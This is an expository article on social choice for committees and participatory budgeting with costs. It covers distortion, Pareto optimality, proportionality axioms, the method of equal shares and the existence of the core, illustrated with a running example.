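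For rankings, Benadè and colleagues divide the projects into groups of similar cost. Within each group, they make a shortlist by giving a project 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third, and so on. Half the time, the rule picks a group at random and funds randomly chosen projects from its shortlist. The other half, it funds a single random project, in case the value is spread thinly over projects that missed the shortlists.

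A simple rule without randomization funds the project that the most voters rank first. Its distortion is at most m², because at least n/m of the n voters rank that project first and each of them has a utility of at least 1/m for it. The same argument applies to a committee of k members if the rule first removes every candidate above the cost ceiling and each voter's utilities for the remaining candidates are assumed to sum to 1. The rule then elects the candidate with the most first places and the k − 1 cheapest others. In the example this gives {a, e, f}, whose distortion of 1.78 is far below the bound of 36.

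For a single winner, *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) removed the logarithmic factor from the earlier bound, so the best distortion for rankings grows in proportion to √m. For rankings with costs, the same paper reports a bound of √m × log m, achievable even by a rule under which no voter gains by lying. Choosing one winner is the special case in which every project costs the whole budget, so the distortion with costs can't grow more slowly than √m. *Submodular Participatory Budgeting* (2024) extends the bound with costs to voters for whom an extra project adds less value the more projects they already have.

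Asking voters for more detail lowers the distortion. If voters sort the candidates by t fixed thresholds, the best distortion for small committees without costs grows like the (t + 1)-th root of m, according to *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (2026). By this measure, one fixed threshold is about as informative as a ranking, and adding a second reduces the growth from the square root of m to the cube root.

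### Testing ballots on votes from Boston

Benadè and colleagues also tested the ballots on data from participatory budgeting votes in Boston in 2015 and 2016, each with ten projects. They drew groups of 5 to 10 voters and generated random utilities that fitted the voters' real ballots. They worked out how these voters would have filled in each type of ballot, and compared the welfare of the chosen projects with the best possible welfare.

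Deterministic rules that minimised distortion lost only 2 to 3 per cent of the possible welfare on average. Threshold approval did best. The worst was a method that cities use, in which voters approve four projects and the city funds the most popular ones until the money runs out.

The advantage of threshold approval may be smaller in practice. The researchers chose its threshold using separate data, and their simulated voters knew their utilities exactly. A real voter would have to judge, for example, whether a project deserves at least 100 of 1,000 imaginary points. Benadè and colleagues call for experiments on how hard people find each ballot.

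The case against knapsack ballots also depends on the assumption about utilities. Goel and colleagues, who introduced these ballots, assume roughly that a voter values a result by how much it overlaps with the voter's own set. Under that assumption, funding the projects that appear on the most ballots maximises welfare. Benadè and colleagues object that a voter may also value projects that didn't fit into their own set. Flanigan and Volić point out that approval ballots don't show what a voter would give up to fund something else. On real votes, *Rank, Pack, or Approve* (2024) found that ballots where voters approve four projects favour more expensive projects than knapsack ballots do.

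### When only some members matter to a voter

Distortion can also be measured in distances, which suits voters who care mainly about the committee members closest to them. In *The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting*, Caragiannis, Shah and Voudouris treat voters and candidates as points in a space, where each voter ranks the candidates by distance. They look for a committee with a small total distance to the voters. If only each voter's nearest member counts and the committee has at least three members, no rule based only on rankings can guarantee a total distance within any fixed factor of the smallest possible.

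To see why, suppose that four candidates, w, x, y and z, compete for three seats, and one voter stands next to each candidate. The voters at w and x rank both of these above y and z, and the other two voters do the opposite. These rankings can arise when w and x are in the same spot and y and z are apart, so that the best committee needs both y and z. The same rankings can also arise when y and z are in the same spot and w and x are apart, so that the best committee needs both w and x. Any committee leaves out one candidate, so in one of the two cases some voter has no representative nearby, although another committee would have given every voter one.

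The result is much better if a voter's distance is measured to the q-th nearest member, where q is more than half of k. A voter might care about this distance if the committee decides by majority. Caragiannis and colleagues show that the total distance can then always be kept within 3 times the best possible, or within 9 times by a fast method.

A budget doesn't weaken these guarantees. The factor of 3 comes from treating each committee as a candidate in an ordinary election, so the group can leave out the unaffordable ones. The fast method holds the election only among committees that are some voter's best affordable one. Let O be the best affordable committee overall and v the voter closest to it. For any two voters, at least one member of O counts for both. Since v is also at least as close to their own best affordable committee as to O, every voter is at most 3 times as far from v's best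 affordable committee as from O. The election can multiply this by another 3, giving a factor of 9.

### Pareto optimality for several voters

A committee is *Pareto optimal* if no other affordable committee is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one. Each voter compares committees by applying an extension principle to their own ranking. Dominance is the same idea applied to the single collective ranking.

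In the example, the responsive extension makes all ten affordable committees Pareto optimal, because any change that it counts as better for the 60 voters is worse for the 40. Under leximax, both camps prefer {a, e, f} to {b, c, f} and {b, d, e}, because it contains each camp's favourite and the second choice of the 40. Five committees remain Pareto optimal: {a, d, f}, {a, e, f}, {b, e, f}, {c, e, f} and {d, e, f}. These include {a, e, f} but only one of the three committees that are undominated in the collective ranking.

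Aziz and colleagues show that without a budget it is easy to find one Pareto optimal committee under the responsive, leximax and worst-member extensions. For the responsive extension, the group can give candidates a lower score for each lower place on a ballot, add up the scores, and elect the k candidates with the highest totals. With a budget, it can use the table of least costs to find and elect the affordable committee with the highest total.

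An even quicker way is to pick one voter with a strict ranking and elect that voter's leximax committee. Any other affordable committee is worse for this voter, so the result is Pareto optimal under both the responsive extension and leximax. But the method ignores all other voters, so Pareto optimality is only a minimum requirement. If the chosen voter comes from the smaller camp, for example, the group elects {d, e, f} and leaves 4 of the 10 budget units unspent.

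If voters judge a committee only by the member they like best, and may rank candidates as tied, finding even one Pareto optimal committee is NP-hard. When some committee includes a top choice of every voter, only such committees are Pareto optimal, so a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one would also solve the hitting set problem.

Testing a given committee is also hard under the responsive extension and leximax. Aziz and colleagues prove this from the vertex cover problem, which is to decide whether k points of a network can touch every link. The candidates are the points plus k reserves, and the committee under test consists of the reserves. For each link and each reserve, one voter likes only that reserve and the two ends of the link. One more voter likes only the two ends of a particular link. Any other committee leaves out at least one reserve, so to satisfy that reserve's voters,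 it must include an end of every link, which also makes it better for the extra voter. The group can therefore improve on the reserves exactly when k points can touch every link.

A group can test for dominance by trying one replacement at a time when there is a single ranking, but not when there are several voters. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, four voters rank four candidates a c b d, a d b c, b c a d and b d a c. All four prefer {a, b} to {c, d}, because {a, b} contains each voter's first and third choices, while {c, d} contains the second and fourth. But every single replacement in {c, d} makes some voter worse off. If the candidates cost 6, 5, 4 and 3 and the budget is 10, {a, b} is unaffordable and {c, d} becomes Pareto optimal.

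The problem without costs is the special case in which every committee is affordable, so a budget can't make these hard tests easy in general. But when voters judge a committee by its worst member, the test is easy without costs and stays easy with a budget. For each voter, the group lists the candidates whom that voter ranks above the member they consider worst in the current committee. It leaves out any candidate whom another voter ranks below the member that other voter considers worst. A better committee exists exactly when, for some voter, the k cheapest candidates on the list fit the budget. In {b, d, e}, the worst member is b for the 40 voters and e for the 60. The list for one of the 40 contains c, d and e, who cost 9 together, so {c, d, e} is better for the 40 and no worse for the 60.

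## Proportional representation when candidates have costs

A committee can be Pareto optimal even if one voter chose it alone. Proportional representation is stricter and requires that a large enough group of voters who agree on what they want get a share of the committee that matches the group's size. When candidates have costs, this share can be measured in places or in money, and the choice of measure can change the result.

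### Groups that agree on their top candidates

For ranked ballots, the usual standard is *proportionality for solid coalitions*, which the philosopher Michael Dummett proposed in 1984. A group of voters *solidly supports* a set of candidates if every voter in the group ranks every candidate in the set above all other candidates, though the voters may order the set differently. If there are n voters and all candidates cost the same, every n/k voters deserve one of the k places. A group with ℓ times that many voters must get at least ℓ members from the set it solidly supports, or the whole set if it has fewer than ℓ candidates.

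In the running example, n/k is about 33, so each camp deserves one place. The 60 voters solidly support {a} and the 40 solidly support {f}, so a and f must both win, and the third place is open. This already conflicts with the collective ranking, where f is not in the top three.

*Proportionally Representative Participatory Budgeting with Ordinal Preferences* (Aziz and Lee, 2019) extends the idea to unequal costs by giving each group a share of the money. With a budget of 10 and 100 voters, each voter controls 0.1 units. The 60 voters control 6, exactly the cost of a, and the other 40 control 4, which covers f and e and leaves 1.

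A group of voters may have a claim even if its share of the budget can't cover its favourite candidate. In one of Aziz and Lee's examples, the budget is 100, and 30 of the 100 voters rank a first and b second. Candidate a costs 50 and b costs 30. The group's share of the budget is 30, which is enough for b but not for a, so the group can demand that a or b wins. If half of the group ranks b above a instead, neither half can afford a or b on its own, but together they still solidly support {a, b}, so they have the same claim.

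### Two axioms for ranked ballots with costs

Aziz and Lee turn such claims into two axioms. If no voter ranks candidates as tied, they come down to the following:

- The *inclusion axiom* fails if a group solidly supports a set, and its share of the budget covers the members elected from that set plus one more candidate from it.
- The *comparative axiom* fails if the group's share covers some selection from the set that costs more than the members elected from it.

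The general definitions also handle ties, and voters with unequal weights, such as someone who votes for several people by proxy.

In the example, the inclusion axiom allows only the committee {a, e, f}. The 60 voters solidly support {a} and can pay for it, so a must win. The 40 voters solidly support {f} and can pay for it, so f must win. They also solidly support {f, e}, which costs 3, so e must win as well. The three winners cost 9 in total, and no other candidate fits within the budget.

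{a, e, f} meets the axiom. The 60 voters have used their whole share on a. The next cheapest candidate for the 40 is d, but adding d would raise the cost of their members from 3 to 6, and their share is only 4. A group with voters from both camps solidly supports only the full set of six, and adding anyone to {a, e, f} would bring the total cost to at least 12, which is over budget. So {a, e, f} is the only affordable set of any size that meets the inclusion axiom.

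No affordable set meets the comparative axiom, which also requires a, e and f. The 40 voters could buy d and f for exactly 4, so the axiom requires spending at least 4 on candidates from {d, e, f}. Since e and f together cost only 3, d would have to win too, and the total of 12 would exceed the budget. The axiom measures a group's representation by the money spent on its candidates, so it ranks d and f above e and f, although all 40 voters prefer e to d. Aziz and Lee show that even with a single voter, the axiom can be impossible to meet, and finding a set that meets it is NP-hard, so the inclusion axiom is more useful.

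### The expanding approvals rule

Aziz and Lee prove that some affordable set always meets the inclusion axiom, because their *expanding approvals rule* finds one in polynomial time:

1. Give each voter an equal share of the budget.
2. In round j, treat each voter as a supporter of their top j candidates. Start with j = 1.
3. If the supporters of an unelected candidate together have enough money to pay for that candidate, elect the candidate and collect exactly the cost from them.
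4. When there is no such candidate, go on to the next round. Stop when nobody else fits within the budget.

| Round | Candidate | Supporters | Money they have | Cost | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | the 60 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | f | the 40 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | e | the 40 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

To see why the result meets the axiom, suppose a group solidly supports a set of j candidates, and its share of the budget covers the elected members of the set plus one unelected candidate in it, x. Through round j, the group's voters support only candidates in the set, so they have paid at most the cost of its elected members. They can still pay for x, so the rule would have elected x before moving to the next round. The rule can't have stopped earlier, because the unspent budget equals all voters' unspent money and so still covers x. The argument holds no matter how supporters split a candidate's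 cost or which candidate the rule elects first when several qualify.

A single vote can change the outcome. If the camps have 59 and 41 voters, the larger one controls 5.9 units and can't pay for a. It buys b in round 2 instead, and the result is {b, e, f}, which costs 8. The budget would also have covered {a, e, f}. That committee meets the axiom too, because the 59 voters now have a claim to a or b, not to a in particular. A group using the rule could check at the end whether the leftover money is enough for an improvement such as replacing b with a.

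### One collective ranking, two electorates

The committee {a, d, f} costs 10 and dominates {a, e, f} on the collective ranking because d ranks above e. Leximax, leximin and every other method that respects dominance therefore never elect {a, e, f}, the only committee that meets the inclusion axiom.

Now suppose that all 100 voters rank the candidates a b c d e f. Borda's and Kemeny's methods give the same collective ranking as before, but this time every voter prefers {a, d, f} to {a, e, f}. A method that uses only the collective ranking and the costs cannot distinguish the two cases, so it must elect the same committee in both. If that committee is {a, e, f}, the method goes against a unanimous preference in the second case, and if it is any other committee, the method fails the inclusion axiom in the first.

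In this example the conflict exists only because the 40 voters rank e second. Suppose enough of them instead rank d second and e third that fewer than 30 still have f and e on top. The voters who still rank e second then control less than the 3 units that f and e cost, so they can't demand both. The 40 together can still demand f and one of d and e. The collective ranking stays the same, and {a, d, f} now meets the axiom.

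The axiom also ignores the number of places. When all 100 voters agree, it requires a and then c, which together cost exactly 10, so it accepts only the two-member set {a, c}. A group that needs exactly k members can instead add the leximax look-ahead to the expanding approvals rule, and elect a candidate only if an affordable committee of k contains that candidate and everyone already elected. This version always fills every place, because by the last round all voters support all candidates and can pay for anyone who fits. When the voters agree, it is the same as the leximax algorithm and elects {a, d, f}. With the two camps it elects {a, e, f}, so its result reflects the difference that the collective ranking hides, but it no longer guarantees the inclusion axiom in full.

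The group can also limit voters' claims to their share of the places. The 40 voters are entitled to 1.2 of the three places and the 60 to 1.8, so each camp can claim only one member. Candidates a and f must win, the last place is open, and {a, d, f} is acceptable. This limit matters most when some candidates are very cheap. If money alone counts, ten voters who rank f first can force f onto the committee even if the other 90 rank f last, whereas it takes 34 voters if places count too.

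### The method of equal shares

The *method of equal shares* also gives each voter an equal part of the budget, but it uses scores to decide who pays what. Skowron (2026), in *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities*, defines it for candidates with costs:

1. For each unelected candidate, find the price per point at which the voters can cover the cost. Each voter pays this price times the score they gave the candidate, or all the money they have left if that is less.
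2. Elect the candidate with the lowest price per point and collect the payments.
3. Repeat until the voters can't pay for anyone else.

Suppose each voter in the example gives 5 points to their first choice, 4 to their second, and so on down to 0. The table shows payments in hundredths of a unit, so each voter starts with 10.

| Elected | Cost in units | Paid by each of the 60 | Paid by each of the 40 |
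|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 0 | 2.50 |
| e | 2 | 0.91 | 3.64 |
| d | 3 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| c | 4 | 6.59 | 0.11 |

The method elects the four cheapest candidates and spends the whole budget. This is reasonable if the number of members isn't fixed, because the 60 voters get 6 points from c, d and e together and only 5 from a. But if the group has three places and the method stops after the third candidate, it elects {d, e, f}, which every other affordable committee dominates, and leaves 4 units unspent. Equal shares favours candidates who give good value for money, which is a poor guide when the money saved can't buy another member.

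#### Using rankings instead of scores

According to Rey and Maly, equal shares also has a version for strict rankings, whose inventors link it to Aziz and Lee's framework. Very steep scores, where each place on a ballot is worth vastly more than the next, give a rule of this kind. The voters who rank a candidate highest then pay everything they have before voters who rank it lower pay a noticeable amount. As a result, the candidate with the lowest price per point is one whose supporters can pay for it in the earliest round of expanding approvals. The scores also settle which of several such candidates goes first and how the supporters split the cost. In the example, this rule elects f, a and e, in that order.

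#### Money left over

Equal shares can stop while there is still enough money for another candidate. In Skowron's example, three voters have 2 units each, and the method elects two candidates for 4 units in total. A third candidate costs exactly the 2 units that remain, but the two voters who support that candidate have only 5/3 units between them. The rest belongs to a voter who gives the candidate no points.

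One way to spend the leftover budget is the skip rule, which funds whatever still fits in order of popularity and so lets the largest group decide how to spend the remainder. Another, which keeps the idea that supporters pay, is to rerun the method with slightly more imaginary money per voter, raising the amount as long as the result stays within the real budget. With 13/6 units each instead of 2, Skowron's voters can pay for all three candidates, who together cost exactly 6.

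More money doesn't solve the problem of unfilled or badly filled places. With evenly spaced scores, the method still picks f, e and d first, however much money each voter has. A group with a fixed number of places to fill does better with rankings and the look-ahead.

#### Equal shares in cities

The Polish town of Wieliczka used equal shares for a public vote in 2023, and the Swiss city of Aarau used it later that year. Maly (2023) notes in *The core of an approval-based PB instance can be empty* that in real votes of this kind, a voter is usually assumed to value a funded project in proportion to its cost. Under this assumption, if 80 people vote for a project and all of them can pay their part, its price per point is 1/80, whatever the project costs. Equal shares therefore goes through the projects in order of votes, as the skip rule does, except that a project's supporters must still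 have enough money to pay for it.

Suppose a city has a budget of 10, and ten projects cost 2 each. Sixty residents vote for five of them and forty vote for the other five. The skip rule funds all five of the larger group's projects and none of the smaller group's. Under equal shares, each resident gets 0.1 to spend. The sixty split the cost of their projects equally and run out of money after three. The forty can pay for two, so spending divides 6 to 4, in proportion to the groups' sizes.

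#### What the method guarantees

Skowron proves that equal shares satisfies *extended justified representation up to one*. Suppose a group's share of the budget covers the cost of a set of candidates, and everyone in the group gives each of these candidates at least a certain minimum score. Then for at least one voter in the group, the total score they gave the winners is at least the sum of those minimums, or would exceed it if one more candidate from the set won.

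This allowance for one more candidate is large for small committees. In the example with evenly spaced scores, even {d, e, f} has the property. It gives the 60 voters only 3 points, while candidate a, which they could buy, would give them 5. But adding a to the committee would give them 8 points, more than 5, so the property isn't violated. {a, d, f} has the property too. The guarantee is more useful in a city that funds dozens of projects, where one project is a small part of what each group gets.

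Skowron also strengthens the property so that it counts what each winner costs its supporters, and proves that equal shares still satisfies it. Without the allowance for one candidate, the stronger property can be impossible to meet. For example, if two voters want different candidates and there is money for only one, the other voter gets nothing, which violates the property. Skowron also gives a fast test for the property. For each losing candidate, it starts with all voters and repeatedly removes those who already do well enough. If a group that still values the candidate remains at the end, that group has a justified complaint. A city can run this test on the result of any rule, including the skip rule.

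### The core

The *core* is a stricter and older idea from economics. A committee is in the core if no group of voters could use its share of the budget to buy a set that every member prefers. The members don't have to agree on a ranking or on scores.

With evenly spaced scores, {a, d, f} is not in the core. It gives the 40 voters 8 points, but with their 4 units they could buy e and f, worth 9. {a, e, f} is in the core. It gives the 40 voters 9 points and the 60 voters 6, and neither camp can do better alone. A group with voters from both camps would need a set worth at least 10 points to the 40 and 7 to the 60, or 17 in total. Each candidate is worth 5 points to the two camps combined, so the set would need at least four members. The only affordable set of four, {c, d, e, f}, gives the 60 voters 6 points, the same as {a, e, f}.

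#### An election with an empty core

Sometimes no affordable set is in the core. Maly gives an example in which voters value each project they approve by its cost. Three voters share a budget of 15, so each controls 5. Each pair of voters has a joint project that costs 8, and each voter has two personal projects, which cost 5 and 2.

- If no joint project wins, every voter gets at most 7. Any two of them can pool their 10 units and buy their joint project, worth 8 to both.
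- If a joint project wins, say that of voters 1 and 2, there is no money for a second one. Voter 3 must get the personal project that costs 5, since voter 3 could buy it alone.
- This leaves 2 units, enough for one small project, so voter 1 or voter 2 goes without theirs. Suppose it is voter 1, who then has 8, while voter 3 has at most 7. These two can pool 10 units and buy their own joint project and voter 1's small one. Voter 1 now has 10 and voter 3 has 8.

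Every possible result therefore has a group that would rather take its money and leave.

#### Approximate stability

The core can be empty, so Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019, *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*) ask how closely a committee can always approximate it. They call a committee c-approximately stable if, for any set of candidates, the fraction of voters who prefer that set to the committee is less than c times the fraction of the budget the set costs. The core consists of the 1-approximately stable committees. They prove that a 32-approximately stable committee always exists, whatever the candidates cost and however voters rank committees, provided that adding members never makes a committee worse for any voter.

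The method spends half the budget on a committee that at least three quarters of the voters find acceptable compared with a lottery over committees that is stable on average. It then sets those voters aside and spends a quarter of the budget on the rest, then an eighth, and so on, which keeps the total cost within the budget. Each round leaves at most a quarter of the remaining voters, while the spending only halves, so the complaints from all rounds add up to at most a fixed multiple of the number that exact stability would allow.

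The result also holds when there are several limited resources. Places can be one of them, so the result covers committees that cost at most W and have at most k members, with each group entitled to its share of both the budget and the places. It doesn't guarantee exactly k members, because filling the last place may still require replacing someone.

*Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) lowers the factor from 32 to 6.24 and gives an efficient method with a factor of 11.6 for cases where the number of alternatives is manageable. Jiang and colleagues show that no general guarantee can go below 2.

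These results are important because they hold for any preferences, but their factors guarantee almost nothing for a small committee, such as three people chosen by a department. Even the cheapest candidate in the running example, f, costs a tenth of the budget. With a factor of 32, a group would need 320 voters to object, and there are only 100, so every affordable committee passes. With a factor of 6.24, a group can object only in favour of f alone, and it needs about 63 voters.

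#### Where exact existence stands

For approval ballots, whether the core always contains a committee was an open question for almost a decade. In May 2026, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* settled it only for elections with few different ballots. In September, Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that the core always contains a committee when all candidates cost the same and voters judge a committee by how many of its members they approve. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the voting rule and the proof in a long session with the authors, and a version of the proof checked in Lean confirms the result.

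In the proof, each voter divides one unit of imaginary money between payments to winners they approve and a reserve. Each winner may receive at most n/k in total. The supporters of each loser must together have less than n/k in reserve, and no voter may pay any winner more than their own reserve.

If such payments exist, no group can do better alone. Suppose every voter in a group prefers some set T that the group's share covers. If we charge each voter in the group their existing payments for the winners in T and their reserve for each approved loser in T, each owes at least one unit, because they approve more candidates in T than in the committee and the reserve is at least as large as any payment. But each candidate in T collects at most n/k, and the losers collect strictly less, so the group is too small to be entitled to T. Becker and colleagues prove that the committee that lets voters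 spread their money most evenly always has such payments. Finding that committee is NP-hard, but a polynomial-time search also ends at a committee in the core. It swaps one member at a time and stops when no swap makes the spread noticeably more even.

Later that month, *Core Up-To-One for Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extended the method to unequal costs and to voters who give scores. Some affordable set always exists for which no group can use its share of the budget to raise every member's total by at least the value of that member's favourite candidate. If voters only count how many of their approved candidates are chosen, any improvement is at least one candidate, so the set is in the exact core. This answers a question that Maly left open in 2023.

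| What a voter counts | Costs | Is there always something in the core? |
|---|---|---|
| Number of approved winners | equal | yes (Becker and colleagues) |
| Number of approved winners | unequal | yes (Skowron) |
| Total cost of approved winners | unequal | no (Maly) |
| Sum of any scores | equal or unequal | no, but it holds up to one candidate (Skowron) |

How voters value a project matters more here than its cost. This is awkward for cities, because in practice they usually make the assumption in the third row. Neither theorem covers a committee that must have exactly k members and stay within a budget, because Becker and colleagues assume equal costs and Skowron does not fix the committee's size.

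### When the group wants the best individuals

Some groups have good reason to reject proportionality. If the voters are judges trying to identify the best people, a minority's ballots are evidence about quality, and the minority has no right to a share of the budget. The department's staff don't each own an equal part of its salary money. Proportionality would let 40 judges appoint e even though 60 consider d better.

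A simple probability model gives this position some support. Suppose that each judge independently picks the better of two candidates with probability 0.6. A 60 to 40 split for d over e is then (0.6/0.4)²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely if d is better than if e is better. On these assumptions, electing e to please the smaller camp is a mistake, and {a, d, f} is the right choice.

But independent errors would scatter the ballots over many different rankings, whereas in the example 40 voters reverse the order of the other 60 on all 15 pairs. This looks much more like two groups that want different things. A hiring panel that finds such a pattern should ask whether its two camps are applying the same criteria before it trusts the majority or divides the places between them. When a city decides what to build with residents' taxes, there is no correct ranking, so the case for proportional shares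 is much stronger.

### Proportional collective rankings

The squared Kemeny rule of Lederer and colleagues makes the collective ranking itself proportional, but choosing a committee from that ranking with leximax doesn't settle the conflict in the example. Under the rule, 90 rankings tie, and the committee depends on which one the group uses. Leximax elects {a, e, f} from f a b c e d, {b, c, f} from c b a f e d, and {b, d, e} from b e d a c f.

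A ranking whose top candidates form a proportional committee at every cutoff would be better. For the two camps, a f b e c d is such a ranking. Its top three are a, f and b, and its top five are three favourites of the larger camp and two of the smaller. With the original costs, leximax applied to this ranking skips b, who no longer fits the budget, and elects {a, e, f}, the committee that the inclusion axiom requires. The conflict with dominance disappears because this ranking places e above d.

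But this depends on the costs. Suppose that a, b and c cost 2 each, d costs 1, e costs 5 and f costs 7, with the same voters and ranking as before. Leximax takes a, then f, then d, for a total cost of 10. Candidate f ranks second because the 40 voters deserve one of the three places, but their share of the money is 4 and f costs 7. The 60 voters could have bought a, b and c with their share of 6, but they get only a. A ranking made without the costs can't divide both places and money fairly, because f's position is set before its cost is known.
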